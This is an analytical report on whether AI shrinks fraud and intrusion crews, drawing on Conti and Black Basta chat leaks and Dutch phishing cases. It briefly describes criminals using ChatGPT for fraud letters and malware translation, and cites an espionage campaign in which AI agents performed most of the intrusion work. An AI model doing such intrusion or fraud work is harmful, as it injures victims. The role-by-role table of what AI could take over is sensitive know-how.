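# Does AI shrink criminal crews? Measuring changes in the size and division of labor of fraud and intrusion groups

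## What a criminal crew is and how AI could change its size

Organized fraud and computer intrusion are usually group work. Somebody writes or obtains the software, somebody breaks into the network or talks to the victim, and somebody moves the money. A crew consists of the people who knowingly work together on one such operation, whether or not they belong to a lasting group. A role is a set of tasks that one person in the operation usually performs. Examples include the intruder and the money mule, a person whose bank account or identity is used to receive stolen money and pass it on.

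Language models can now do parts of this work. They write fluent messages in many languages, and they write software. As AI agents, they use software tools to take a series of actions with little or no human direction at each step. If one offender can do what used to take a team, more people can attempt serious crime, because they no longer have to find accomplices and trust them. Police would also lose potential witnesses, because someone who works alone has no accomplice who could be arrested and testify in exchange for a lighter sentence.

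It is hard to establish whether crews are getting smaller. Offenders rent much of the labor they use, so it is unclear whom to count, and AI can make a crew more productive without shrinking it. It helps to start with what determined crew size before AI.

### Steps and roles

Criminologists commonly break an operation down into a "crime script", a series of scenes with roles, props and locations. The term comes from Cornish, in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* (1994). He took the idea of a script from cognitive science, where it means what a person knows about a routine event, such as ordering, eating and paying at a restaurant. In Cornish's example, professional car theft has five stages: theft, concealment, disguise, marketing and disposal.

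Cornish wanted scripts for crime prevention, since every scene is a point at which somebody could block the operation. They are just as useful for counting people, because the investigator has to consider stages that nobody observed. Cornish suggested that police may pay more attention to how thieves disguise a stolen car, which helps detection, than to facts that would help prevent the theft. To reveal such gaps, he proposed a general template that runs from preparation through the main act to aftermath and exit, which the investigator fills in for each type of crime. In fraud, an obvious gap is the cash-out, the step that turns stolen data, access or credit into money the offenders can spend. Victims know of the person who wrote the messages but rarely learn anything about the people who handled the cash-out, so a crew size estimated from victims' accounts will be too low.

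A research summary from Public Safety Canada (2016) similarly describes criminal markets as a "value chain" in which each step needs its own information, goods and people. An analyst can then identify the roles on which the chain depends. A later paper, *Rewriting the Script*, found script analysis's foundation in cognitive science unclear and too narrow for the research that now uses it. That objection matters little here, because a headcount requires the sequence of steps but no theory of how offenders remember it.

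Cornish also observes that offenders, unlike diners helped by restaurant staff, face resistance, such as victims who hesitate and locks that hold. Experienced offenders therefore know several ways through the same scene, and their scripts grow mainly by adding responses to obstacles. Software that handles the routine version of a scene may still leave a person on call for when it fails, and the number of people it can replace depends on how often that happens.

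### Why crews have the size they have

A script lists roles but not how many people fill them. One person could play every role, or eighty people could play the same role side by side. *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (Becker and Murphy 1994, first published in 1992) gives a general economic account of this choice in a short model.

Suppose that a product requires many tasks and that the slowest task limits total output. A team of *n* identical workers splits the tasks equally, so in a larger team each worker has fewer tasks and more time to learn and practice each one. In Becker and Murphy's worked case, output per head is *A·n*^θ, where *A* reflects general knowledge and θ, which is greater than zero, measures how much time spent learning a task raises productivity on it. If nothing else affected output, each new member would raise output per head, and everyone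 in the market should join a single team.

Coordination stops that from happening. As a team grows, its members have more reason to shirk, and those with an indispensable part can hold out for a bigger share. Messages go astray. Becker and Murphy put all of this into a cost per member, *C*, which rises with *n*. Net output per head is then

*y = B(H, n) − C(n)*

where *B* is the gross output per head and *H* is general knowledge. The best team size is the point at which one more member adds as much to *C* as to *B*. If specialization brings no gain at all, *B* stays flat as *n* grows, and the most efficient "team" has one member.

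It is tempting to read the one-person crew straight off this result. If a model supplies the skill that a specialist used to spend months acquiring, the gain from specializing shrinks, and the best team shrinks with it. But the same model also yields the opposite prediction. Becker and Murphy show that

*dn\*/dH = B*<sub>nH</sub> */ (C*<sub>nn</sub> *− B*<sub>nn</sub>*)*

where *n\** is the best team size and the subscripts stand for derivatives. The denominator is positive at an optimum. So more knowledge makes teams larger whenever *B*<sub>nH</sub> is positive, that is, whenever knowledge raises the gain from adding another specialist. They assume that it does, and the history of legal work mostly bears them out: probably no more than 15 percent of nineteenth-century physicians were specialists, against over 75 percent of American physicians in the late twentieth century. AI that translates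 between crew members or keeps their records would also lower *C*, which again favors larger teams.

The disagreement is therefore about how AI affects specialist skill. Crews should shrink where AI replaces that skill and grow where it makes specialists more valuable or easier to manage. The theory does not show which effect is stronger in fraud or intrusion, and the answer could differ by role.

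Coordination costs depend on whether workers trust each other and whether courts enforce their contracts, and a criminal employer can count on neither. Peter Reuter, an economist then at the Rand Corporation, traced the consequences in the early 1980s. He and Jonathan Rubinstein had studied illegal lotteries, bookmaking and loansharking in New York in the mid-1970s. They found numerous small and often short-lived businesses, although official accounts described such markets as centrally controlled by a single group.

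Reuter's *The Organization of Illegal Markets* uses the risk of informants to explain why illegal businesses tend to stay small. Police rank the people in an illegal trade by importance, and everybody in the trade knows that a minor figure can usually stay free by informing on a bigger one. Employees are therefore the boss's greatest danger, because they know the most about the boss's past and future dealings. A boss can split the business into cells, pay above the market wage, frighten people or hire relatives, but these measures cost money or work only for a small number of people. Employees also have reason to worry about one another, so the more of them work in one place, the higher the wage each will want for the added risk. As a result, the business forgoes economies of scale that a legal firm would use.

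Difficulty borrowing also limits the growth of an illegal business. It has no audited books to show a lender and no collateral that a court would help the lender recover, and it seldom outlives the person who runs it. It therefore has to fund growth from profits. Reuter argued only that illegality makes a business smaller than it would be if it were legal, not that it keeps the business below any absolute size. Paoli, in *The paradoxes of organized crime*, reaches the compatible conclusion that illegal markets have no built-in tendency to produce large criminal enterprises.

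Reuter's argument suggests that offenders may have reason to use AI even when it is no faster or better than a person. Illegal businesses spend most of their money on labor, and in his account that money pays workers more for their risk than for their time. Software doesn't need to be paid for risk. It also can't inform on its employer in exchange for a lighter sentence, although the company that runs a model may hold records that police can obtain. An offender might therefore sensibly choose a mediocre chatbot over a capable accomplice, and a study that compared only how well the two perform the task would miss why. Human accomplices are not always hard to match, either. Reuter mentions an undercover policeman who rose quickly in an illegal lottery and attributed his success to arriving on time.

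The incentive is weaker where arrest is unlikely. In 2007 the criminologists Carlo Morselli, Cynthia Giguère and Katia Petit described the general problem as a trade-off between efficiency and security. A crew whose members share information freely can act quickly and handle more business, but each contact exposes somebody. A crew that keeps its members apart and recruits only trusted people is harder to detect but slower. Researchers often illustrate the trade-off with "time-to-task", meaning how long a group can wait before it acts. A trafficking business has to deliver repeatedly, so it leans towards efficiency, while a terrorist cell preparing one attack can wait and put security first. Manzi and Calderoni write in *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact* (2026) that the evidence does not consistently support such a clear divide between criminals and terrorists.

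Manzi and Calderoni tested the trade-off between efficiency and security with a computer simulation of a drug trafficking organization, using data from a large police investigation into a Camorra group in Naples. Some versions of the organization favored efficiency, some favored security, and some fell in between. The researchers varied how many people the police arrested and when, and tracked survival, membership and revenue over five simulated years. Efficient organizations did better under light enforcement, but secure ones gained a survival advantage as arrests increased. The simulation is based on a single case that involves moving physical goods, so its numbers do not apply to online crime. But the value of a small, closed crew probably depends on police pressure there too.

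A person working with AI agents could face less of a trade-off between capacity and the risk of being informed on, because an agent adds capacity without being a possible informant. A fraud operation based where police leave it alone benefits less from this, and may keep hiring people as long as they are cheap.

### Rented labor and three ways to count

Much of the work in online crime happens outside the crew. Crime-as-a-service is the sale or rental of criminal tools and labor, which lets buyers use what their own crew lacks.

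Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, describe how cybercrime came to be divided among specialized businesses. In the 1980s and early 1990s, a small number of fairly skilled people built their own tools and experimented with them. A market for tools developed later, but the tools were hard to use and buyers needed help setting them up. Producers found it more profitable to sell access and support together as a service. Different businesses could then take on different steps of a crime. One group specialized in breaking into computer systems and selling access, while another rented out a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Some kinds of cybercrime came to need only a few low-paid employees with almost no technical skill.

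All of that happened before generative AI, so it is the baseline for measuring AI's effect. Uplift is how much more an offender can do with AI than with the other tools available, including any that can be rented. An untrained person who carries out an intrusion with a chatbot's help has gained little if a cheap service would have done the same job. The market for these services may also widen by itself. Mauko (2026), in *Cybercrime as a Service*, expects that organized crime groups and extremists may turn to them as they become more accessible.

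Illegal businesses have long bought services from outsiders. Reuter observed that they tended to do this rather than hire employees, though he found arguments for both. An employee is more loyal than an outside supplier and easier to find again, but also learns more about the boss. Marijuana importers, for example, hired flights from independent operators, and drug enforcement agencies took advantage by setting up their own flight services. This qualifies the worry about lost witnesses, because an offender with no accomplices can still have suppliers, any of whom may be an informant or a police officer.

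Another question is who belongs to the crew. In *The Organization of Illegal Markets* (National Institute of Justice, 1985), Reuter considers bookmakers' "runners", who collect bets on commission. He suggests treating a runner who works for several bookmakers as an outsider, because no single bookmaker can direct what the runner does. A runner who works for only one bookmaker falls "on the margin of membership". Control and exclusivity are reasonable tests, but they often give unclear answers online, and Europol's *Decoding the EU's most threatening criminal networks* (2026) describes a criminal world too fluid for fixed structures and traditional roles.

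Because crews can buy labor and tools from outsiders, it is better to keep three headcounts than one. The first covers only the people in the crew. The second adds people whose labor the crew buys for the operation, such as hired callers or launderers who take a fee. The third covers the whole supply chain, including people who write the tools and run the servers and may never hear of the particular victim. For example, an offender might work alone, rent a ready-made phishing kit (software for fake messages and websites that collect passwords), pay a call shop to ring the victims, and send the money through professional launderers. The first count is then one, the second may be in the dozens, and the third may be larger still.

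The widest count comes close to what Becker and Murphy mean by a team, which can span many firms. A company that supplies car doors to General Motors, for example, is part of the team that makes the car. Taken literally, this definition would put a telephone network's engineers on the team behind every phone fraud. For crime, it makes sense to count only people who knowingly serve offenders. Even then, a developer with five hundred customers may do only a little work for each, and adding up the supply chains of all five hundred operations would count that developer five hundred times. Measuring hours of labor instead would solve this problem, but offenders seldom record their hours.

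AI can move work from one count to another. If an offender replaces a hired call shop with a chatbot, the second count falls and the crew stays the same size. If a crew dismisses its own programmer and subscribes to a criminal AI service, the crew shrinks while the supply chain may gain people. Hughes and colleagues use two scenarios to show the range of possibilities. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", sellers combine existing services into a package that automates much of a gang's work and that one person can run. All three counts could then fall. In "Vibercrime", named after the practice of producing software by describing it to a chatbot, AI makes it easier to start committing cybercrime but doesn't change its economic structure, so new people enter and rent from the same suppliers as everyone else.

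### What AI could do to a crew

Even with the counting rule fixed, AI could change a crew in several ways, not all of which make it smaller. One is labor saving, uplift that lets fewer people, or fewer hours, produce the same criminal output. A crew might use it to produce the same output with fewer people or to produce more with the same people, and only the first makes the crew smaller. AI might also allow less skilled people to fill the existing roles. This is skill substitution, in which a person without a skill does a task that used to require it, and it can leave the headcount unchanged. Finally, AI might add people to a crew by creating new roles, such as supervising chatbots and stepping in when they fail.

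These effects can easily hide one another, as a hypothetical example shows. In a fraud operation of 100 people, 80 chat with victims and 20 manage, maintain the computers and move the money. If AI triples what each chatter can do, the operation can reach as many victims as before with about 27 chatters (80 ÷ 3) and the original 20 other staff, or about 47 people in total.

The managers may prefer to expand. If they double the number of victims and every role grows in proportion, they need about 53 chatters and 40 others, or about 93 people.

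| | Victims, relative to the start | Chatters | Others | Total | People per starting volume of victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 80 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Chat output tripled, same victims | 1 | 27 | 20 | 47 | 47 |
| Chat output tripled, victims doubled | 2 | 53 | 40 | 93 | 47 |
| The same, but the others do not grow | 2 | 53 | 20 | 73 | 37 |

The labor behind each victim has fallen by more than half, although the headcount only fell from 100 before the expansion to 93 after it. Someone who compared only the headcounts might reasonably conclude that AI had changed very little. Proceeds per head, the money an operation takes divided by the number of people who worked on it, would have more than doubled if each victim lost as much as before.

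The number of crews can mislead in the same way. If two separate operations with 47 people each replaced one with 93, the number of victims and offenders would be practically the same, but the average crew would be half as large. Average crew size can therefore fall without a fall in the number of people who live from fraud.

Skill substitution is even harder to detect. Suppose the eighty chatters needed good English, and a translation model removes that requirement. The operation still employs 100 people, but the change affects who can apply for the job and probably what it pays. This would not show up in a headcount or in proceeds per head, at least until cheaper recruits allowed the operation to grow.

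The volume of business fixes the number of people who do not chat at twenty, so improving the chatting alone could not bring the crew below twenty at the original output. Getting to one person would require AI or rented services to take over management and the handling of money as well. The doubling of victims is also an assumption. Hughes and colleagues adopt an account of criminal growth in which a low barrier to entry is only one of six conditions. Bottlenecks can still hold an operation back after it has started, and competition for the same resources eventually limits its growth. They identify the dull logistical work of administration, customer management and cashing out as a main obstacle to growth. If the fraud operation cannot find more money mules, it has little reason to double its conversations and is more likely to use fewer chatters, which makes the crew smaller.

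## Conti: the staff of a ransomware group before generative AI

Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for the key. Most groups that use it also copy the files and threaten to publish them. Conti, a Russian-speaking group that appeared in 2020, was one of the largest, with at least 700 victims. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, Conti declared support for the Russian government. Two days later, a new Twitter account began publishing the group's internal messages. The messages run from June 2020 to the beginning of March 2022, about nine months before the release of ChatGPT, with a ten-week gap in the winter of 2020–21.

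Conti left a more detailed record of its staff than any other intrusion crew from before generative AI, but it was unusual. *Conti Inc.* (Ruellan, Paquet-Clouston and Garcia, 2023) notes that most research finds cybercrime groups to be small and loosely organized. It cites a study based on interviews with more than 200 people linked to cybercrime that found that firms with offices and regular staff develop where offenders have little fear of arrest. Reuter's account of illegal businesses would predict the same.

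### How many people worked for Conti

Counting usernames gives the highest estimates. Ruellan and colleagues found 346 people in the messages, while Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023), in *Money Over Morals*, found 463 aliases in almost the same material. These totals include outsiders such as affiliates, who carry out attacks with another group's ransomware and share the proceeds. One person may also have used several names. Many accounts contained very little text, and when Ruellan and colleagues excluded those with fewer than 100 usable words, 137 remained.

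Managers' messages about the payroll give lower numbers. Most are from "Mango", a manager who answered to the group's leader, "Stern". According to Krebs on Security (2022), journalist Brian Krebs's site, Mango put the staff at 62 on 18 July 2021 and at 87 salaried employees on 30 July. Gray and colleagues reproduce another message, in which Mango listed 81 people: a main team of 52, 16 reverse engineers (who take software apart to see how it works), six researchers, four people who gathered public information, and a new team of three. Their salaries totaled $146,294 a month, an average of about $1,800 each.

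It is unclear how much of Conti these figures cover. Krebs treats the 62 as the whole gang, but Synack's *Inside the Conti leaks rattling the cybercrime underground* describes them as one of five or six teams. Gray and colleagues also think Mango's list leaves out part of the organization. If the other teams were as big, Conti had about 310 to 370 people, but nobody has shown that they were.

Bitcoin payments also suggest a staff larger than Mango's. Gray and colleagues traced $21.9 million to addresses that people in the chats had given for their salaries. That is about $1.1 million a month over the 20 months of the logs, more than seven times Mango's payroll. High pay at the top explains some of the difference, but the five best-paid people they could identify had received only about $2.4 million between them. Some of the money may have been unrelated to Conti, since people can use one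 address for several purposes. A staff of 100 in mid-2021 looks like a cautious estimate, and the true number may have been three times as high.

This uncertainty affects any comparison with later crews. Synack cites an estimate by the analysis company Chainalysis that Conti took $180 million in 2021. The true figure is probably higher because many victims never came forward. The estimate works out to $1.8 million per person for a staff of 100 and about $500,000 for a staff of 350, not counting any affiliates. Choosing the larger staff figure for Conti could by itself make it appear that AI had tripled criminals' output.

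Some of the staff may not belong to the crew, if a crew means people who knowingly work together. Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group Paint Picture of a Surprisingly Normal Tech Start-Up* (2022) describes a programmer who had probably built the server side of Trickbot, malware that Conti used, but did not know what it did. A colleague told him it was for analyzing advertisements. Stern said in another chat that coders often worked on a single module without understanding the whole, and that Conti offered them a raise once they worked it out.

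### Pay, hiring and roles

Conti had a human resources department, several physical offices and two paydays a month. Most employees earned $1,000 to $2,000 a month, though Mango claimed that some coders made $5,000 to $10,000. Negotiators received a commission of 0.5 to 1 percent of the ransom. Managers fined people for poor work and used the fines to pay a bonus to the employee of the month. Recruiters searched Russian job sites as well as criminal forums, where, Mango complained, readers accused Conti of hiring "galley slaves".

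Turnover was high. The work was repetitive, rival groups approached senior people, and managers dismissed many employees at once after security breaches. "Bentley", who ran the testing, told a new colleague that the work was "generally not difficult, but monotonous". Testers had to repeat their checks about every four hours, because Microsoft updated its antivirus software that often. Staff worked staggered shifts so that somebody was available day and night to deal with technical faults and with victims who wanted to negotiate.

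Researchers disagree about how specialized these people were. Ruellan and colleagues sorted the messages into five topics, such as business, malware and customer service, and found that only 4 percent of the people they studied kept to one topic. Paternoster, Nazzari and colleagues (2025), in *Inside the leak*, compared people's positions in the communication network with their roles and found a hierarchy with specialized tasks. The two results are compatible, because a tester who also writes about wages, broken servers and holidays covers several topics but has only one job. A headcount depends on people's jobs, which the chats show fairly clearly.

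| Role | Work at Conti | Mainly required | Could current AI take it over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | Wrote malware, server software and control panels | Technical skill | Mostly |
| Tester | Checked malware against security products | Routine effort | Almost entirely |
| Crypter | Altered malware to avoid detection | Technical skill, routine effort | Mostly |
| Reverse engineer | Took apart other groups' malware and other software | Technical skill | Mostly |
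| System administrator | Ran servers, domains and accounts | Technical skill, routine effort | Mostly |
| Intruder | Took over the victim's network and stole data | Technical skill | Much of it |
| Victim researcher | Estimated what a company could pay | Language, routine effort | Almost entirely |
| Negotiator | Bargained with the victim | Language, trust | The messages, but not the decision to settle |
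| Recruiter | Found and interviewed staff | Language, trust | Searching and screening |
| Manager | Assigned work, approved spending, paid people | Trust, control of money | Only the record-keeping |

Most of the people on Mango's list were there to write, test and debug software, which language models can do. It is harder to judge how well AI can handle intrusion, because a mistake can alert the victim. But Jack Alexander, a security consultant writing for the professional association ISACA, cites an espionage campaign in which AI agents did 80 to 90 percent of the work and people stepped in for only four to six decisions per intrusion.

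Replacing Mango's staff would have saved Conti little money. The 81 people on the list cost about $1.8 million a year, which is about 5 percent of the core group's share if it kept a fifth of the $180 million and affiliates took the rest. The risk of informants, which Reuter describes, is a better reason to replace them. A disgruntled affiliate had already published Conti's training materials in August 2021, six months before the much larger leak. A smaller staff would also have meant fewer people to hire, fine and replace.

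That last effect could be large. Conti needed recruiters, paymasters, a head of the offices and most of its team leaders because it had so many employees. With a tenth as many coders and testers, it would have needed fewer of these people, so headcount could fall by more than the share of tasks that AI performs directly.

Somebody would still have to control the main wallets, decide which ransom to accept and convince affiliates that they will be paid. Software can send a payment, but that doesn't give anyone a reason to trust its owner. An AI agent with a modest budget could probably have handled small bills at least as well as Conti's staff, who asked for money for overdue servers and subscriptions several times a week. The group probably lost control of a batch of infected computers because someone forgot a renewal.

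### Black Basta and its use of ChatGPT

Black Basta, led by a former Conti manager known as "Tramp", had access to chatbots, so it can be compared with Conti. In February 2025 somebody leaked about 200,000 of the group's messages, written between September 2023 and September 2024. Yoshikawa, Kasuya and colleagues (2025), in *Behind Black Basta*, counted 49 accounts. Of these, 21 were active for at least 250 days, six for 100 to 249 days, and 22 for less than 100 days. Tramp wrote about two-fifths of the messages.

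Trellix's *Analysis of Black Basta Ransomware Chat Leaks* identifies three of the 49 accounts as belonging to one developer, which leaves at most 47 people. It also describes two offices in Moscow, and Yoshikawa and colleagues found that members ate and slept on site.

Black Basta had much the same roles as Conti, from malware development and intrusion to negotiation and publishing stolen data. It hired some workers for short periods. A handful of phone operators and their manager appear in the chats for about five weeks or less, and one of them was an outsourced worker in Pakistan. The group also rented malware. One program cost $4,000 a month, as much as Conti paid two to four ordinary employees, and the developer of another had 28 subscribers.

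The messages also record several uses of ChatGPT. The leader bought accounts and shared them with members, who used them to write fake formal letters in English, paraphrase text, fix a programming error and translate malware from one programming language to another. One intruder who had accidentally alerted an employee of the victim used ChatGPT to quickly write a reassuring message. A negotiator said that ChatGPT was helping to automate collecting victims' contact details.

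In each of these cases, someone already in the role used AI to do part of it faster. This saved labor, but nothing in these examples indicates that Black Basta dismissed anyone or left a post empty as a result. The group also still needed good programmers. In April 2024 its leader complained that one piece of malware had taken a year to develop because its coder was not as good as the author of the program it replaced. Models have improved much since then, so these examples are evidence about early adoption and only weak evidence of what the same crew would need now.

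The difference in size between the two groups can't be attributed to AI, because Black Basta started in April 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and nobody has published a headcount for its first year. The groups were also counted differently, since Conti's usernames include customers and affiliates, while Black Basta's 49 accounts come from a single leaked chat system.

### Why ransomware groups broke up

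Conti was in trouble even before the leak. The Intercept (2022) reports that an announcement on 21 February 2022 told staff that their boss had gone into hiding and that there was not enough money for everybody's salary, and asked them to take two to three months off. After the leak, the United States offered $10 million for information on five leading members, and The Nightly's *Conti leaks* describes how the business then collapsed. In the Black Basta chats, members recalled that sanctions had stopped victims from paying Conti.

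Police action broke up other groups. In February 2024 an international operation took down LockBit, until then the most active supplier of rented ransomware, and revealed that it had kept stolen data it had promised to delete for victims who paid. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) cites the case in warning victims not to rely on such promises. LockBit later rebuilt its platform and recruited beginners through a $777 entry program. *Inside LockBit* (2025) infers from matching usernames that at least seven affiliates from before the takedown continued on the new platform.

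Offenders also cheat each other. An experienced affiliate of Qilin, currently one of the biggest ransomware groups, left after a dispute over about $48,000 in unpaid commission and founded a rival called The Gentlemen. Black Basta declined amid internal conflicts, and some of its operators took ransoms without providing a working key, according to researchers cited in Security Affairs' *Leaked Black Basta chat logs reveal internal conflicts*. Communications of the ACM reports that members then moved to other groups such as Cactus.

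Some new ransomware brands involve people from earlier groups. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026) links Tramp to a later brand, Devman, so one person appears in the history of three groups. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) finds that many short-lived brands share administrators and affiliates. The report distinguishes programs that almost anyone can join from semi-closed groups, which select their affiliates, and closed groups, which develop their own malware and carry out the attacks themselves.

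Rented ransomware makes it easy to leave one group and start again elsewhere. Gray and colleagues found 17 Conti ransom addresses from which the money went straight to two wallets in a fixed proportion. The core group kept between 5 and 40 percent, most often 20. At Ryuk, Conti's predecessor, the core group's most common share was 35 percent. Qilin's affiliates now keep 80 to 85 percent, which leaves 15 to 20 percent for the core group.

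These shares put a rough limit on what AI is worth to an affiliate who already rents ransomware. For 15 to 20 percent of the ransom, the affiliate gets the work of coders, testers and administrators, and sometimes of negotiators too. If AI did all of this work for free, an affiliate who now keeps 80 percent of the ransom would keep all of it, and so earn 25 percent more. The gain could be greater for people no ransomware program would accept, or who would rather not depend on a partner that might cheat them or be arrested.

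All these causes of fragmentation operated without generative AI, so a shift to smaller groups is not by itself evidence that AI is shrinking crews. AI may have contributed to the shift since then. Europol mentions that AI tools for assembling code, leaked source code and rental platforms help operators change their approach.

The number of groups has also both risen and fallen. Check Point Research counted 51 active groups in the first quarter of 2024, 85 in the third quarter of 2025 and 71 in the first quarter of 2026. The ten largest accounted for 68, 57 and 71 percent of the victims that groups listed on their websites in those quarters. *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026) reports, from newer Check Point figures, that the top ten's share had fallen below half by the third quarter of 2026, with a record number of victims. AI improved throughout this period, so it cannot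 easily explain why the market became more concentrated in early 2026 and then less so. Check Point Research attributes the earlier concentration to surviving groups taking in affiliates from disrupted ones.

Other trackers get very different totals. Europol saw more than 120 active brands in 2025. Help Net Security's *Ransomware in 2026* (2026) reports that the security company Black Kite counted 146 active groups by June 2026, after 61 new ones had appeared in the year to March. The five largest still had 43.6 percent of the victims. None of these trackers counts the people in each group.

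Incident response data are more relevant to the question because they concern actual cases. Coveware, which handles extortion cases for victims, uses the label "Lone Wolf" for attackers outside the known groups. These attackers ranked behind Akira and Qilin in the third quarter of 2025, as SecurityBrief UK reports, but came first in the second quarter of 2026 with 17 percent of cases. That is probably only about 17 attacks, since the percentages Coveware gives for industries and company sizes fit a total of 99 cases. The label also describes affiliation, not headcount, so a "lone wolf" could be three people using leaked ransomware.

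In the same quarter, some of the largest payments went to Silent Ransom, a group that relied heavily on human contact. It phoned law firm employees while posing as technical support, and sometimes sent people into the offices to copy files. Payments to the group helped raise the average payment to $1.88 million, while the median fell to $150,000.

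## Phishing crews in Dutch police files and their money mules

The most detailed evidence on bank fraud crews from before generative AI comes from police investigations. The Dutch criminologist Rutger Leukfeldt and his colleagues have studied many of these. Most of the crews in these cases got into online bank accounts either by collecting login details through phishing messages and websites or by using malware to take control of the victim's computer. Typically, a handful of people ran the operation and a much larger number lent it their bank accounts.

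### How the researchers studied the crews

*Cybercriminal networks, social ties and online forums* (Leukfeldt, Kleemans and Stol, 2017) analyzes 18 Dutch investigations into phishing and malware networks. Leukfeldt's doctoral thesis, *Cybercriminal networks* (2016), covers these 18 cases and nine British, ten American and three German ones, for a total of 40 networks.

The Netherlands has no central register of such investigations, so the researchers asked cybercrime and fraud teams for cases, then asked the officers and prosecutors on those cases whether they knew of others. They also searched court documents and news reports. They accepted only completed investigations, in which the police had enough evidence for a prosecution.

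For each case, the researchers answered a list of questions adapted from the Dutch Organized Crime Monitor, a long-running research program. The questions covered who belonged to the network and what they did, how the members met, how the network grew and what kinds of attack it could carry out. They added questions about online forums and recruitment. The Dutch files were detailed and included material from wiretaps, undercover work and house searches. In the other countries, the researchers had to rely on interviews with investigators and prosecutors, and on court documents where they could get them.

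The method misses every crew that the police never caught or didn't think worth pursuing, probably including many people who worked alone. The foreign cases also came through national agencies, which tend to handle more spectacular cases. The 40 networks are therefore useful for studying how fraud crews divided their work, but they are a poor basis for estimating how common each crew size was.

### Four layers

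All the Dutch networks had the same four layers. Core members planned and coordinated the attacks. Professional enablers sold services to any crew that paid, an early form of crime-as-a-service. Recruited enablers did simpler jobs at a core member's request, and money mules provided bank accounts.

| Layer | Typical work | Numbers in the case files | How they usually joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core members | Planning, coordination, finding the others | One to five in the foreign cases that give a number | Same neighborhood, university, prison or earlier crimes; sometimes a forum |
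| Professional enablers | Malware, false documents, access to mules | No reliable total | Forums or underworld contacts |
| Recruited enablers | For example, bank employees who pass on customer data | No reliable total | An approach from a core member |
| Money mules | Lending an account and bank card | Often hundreds per Dutch network | Friends, schools and sports clubs; sometimes spam email |

A researcher who counted suspects in court records would miss most of the people involved in these networks. *Cybercrime, money mules and situational crime prevention* (Leukfeldt and Kleemans, 2019) draws on 14 Dutch investigations from 2004 to 2014. Bank records often showed hundreds of mules in a single network, but the police questioned only 211 across all 14 cases, an average of 15 per case. Questioning everybody would have taken too long, and the investigators mostly wanted the core members.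 In one Amsterdam case, the police questioned 20 mules from a crew that had used at least 50 to 60 during the investigation alone.

Whether mules belong to the crew is also debatable. Of the 211, 112 admitted helping to cash out stolen money, but 30 of those said they had thought the transfers were legitimate. One had agreed to receive money from an acquaintance's "uncle in Turkey" and had spoken to the uncle on the phone. These statements may be excuses. But even mules who knew about the fraud mostly sold the use of one account and had no part in planning, so it makes more sense to count them as hired labor than as crew members.

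Most crews grew out of friendships and earlier crimes. The researchers knew how 21 of the 22 foreign networks had formed. Eight had relied entirely on people their members already knew, eight had started that way and then used forums to find specialists, and the other five had formed mainly through forums. Mule recruitment was even more local. In 13 of the 14 Dutch investigations, recruiters approached people they knew from the neighborhood, school or sport. *Recruiting co-offenders for financial cybercrime*, a study of 15 closed Dutch investigations, found that crews used the same types of helper and approached them on Telegram and Snapchat as well as in person.

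British cases suggest that this structure is durable. Lusthaus, Kleemans and colleagues (2023), in *Cybercriminal networks in the UK and Beyond*, examined ten closed investigations and found that the people who attacked or deceived victims often formed one group and the people who handled the money another. These groups were allies, and some worked together for a long time. Two banking malware cases, about five years apart, had strikingly similar structures. The mule groups also looked alike whether the money came from malware, fake auctions or business email fraud. The researchers preferred cases with several offenders, so their sample can't be used to estimate how many offenders worked without such allies.

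### How much skill phishing required

*A typology of cybercriminal networks* (2017), by Leukfeldt, Kleemans and Stol, distinguishes low-tech all-rounders from high-tech specialists. Low-tech crews sent phishing emails and then phoned the victims, posing as bank staff, to get the security codes for a transfer. High-tech crews used malware, which could change a payment without anyone speaking to the victim. Low-tech crews usually depended on local contacts, while many high-tech crews had members and victims in several countries.

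More than half of the Dutch networks were both local and low-tech. Only three of the 22 foreign networks carried out low-tech phishing, but that difference may come from how the researchers found their cases.

Neither type needed many experts. One technically skilled person was enough even for a malware attack, and that person could be a hired enabler. Most core members in the Dutch cases had no exceptional technical knowledge, and many had long records of ordinary crime. Roks, Leukfeldt and Densley, in *The Hybridization of Street Offending in the Netherlands*, likewise describe street offenders taking up phishing and fraud. In the Cyber Security Coalition's *Unmasking the offender*, the criminologist Luuk Bekkers gives the example of a suspect whom the police arrested for a robbery with a machete and a gun, and later for online fraud.

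Offenders with no training were already running phishing campaigns in 2012, so AI has little room to replace technical skill in phishing, though a chatbot may make such a campaign quicker. The skill that low-tech crews could not do without was persuading a stranger over the phone to read out a code. AI that can hold such a conversation could save these crews labor and open the role to people who speak the language badly.

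### Why mules may limit the whole operation

A stolen password does not by itself give the offender any money. If a core member transferred the money to their own account, the transfer would identify them, and the bank might be able to reverse it. The crew instead sends the money to a mule's account, and somebody withdraws it in cash before the bank reacts. The trail then ends at the mule, whom the bank holds responsible for the loss, and the crew needs a new account.

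Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, researchers at Microsoft, argued in the early 2010s that the supply of mules limited bank fraud, and that criminals had more stolen passwords than they could use. Leukfeldt, Kruisbergen and colleagues (2020), in *Organized Financial Cybercrime*, also treat handling the money as a major bottleneck. They add that mules generally need accounts in the victim's country, because banks watch for unusual payments and stop many transfers abroad.

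The argument is a case of Becker and Murphy's assumption that the slowest task limits output. Let *V* be the money a crew can reach in victims' accounts in a month, *M* the number of mule accounts it can use, and *k* the amount that each one can carry before the bank blocks it. The crew's monthly proceeds can then be no more than

*min(V, M × k)*

Better phishing raises only *V*. Once *V* is larger than *M × k*, more victims bring in no more money.

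A hypothetical crew has three core members, four people who phone victims, and 100 mule accounts a month that can each take €2,500, so it can cash out at most €250,000 a month. If it already has access to €400,000 in victims' accounts, using AI to triple its number of victims would not increase its proceeds. But AI could replace the four callers, which would shrink the crew from seven people to three and more than double proceeds per head. If the count includes one mule per account, the operation would shrink only from 107 people to 103.

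### Were mules really scarce?

Some evidence supports Florêncio and Herley. In the 22 foreign cases, core members of eight networks hired others to recruit or manage their mules. No other hired service appeared in more than three networks, and only one network hired telephone callers.

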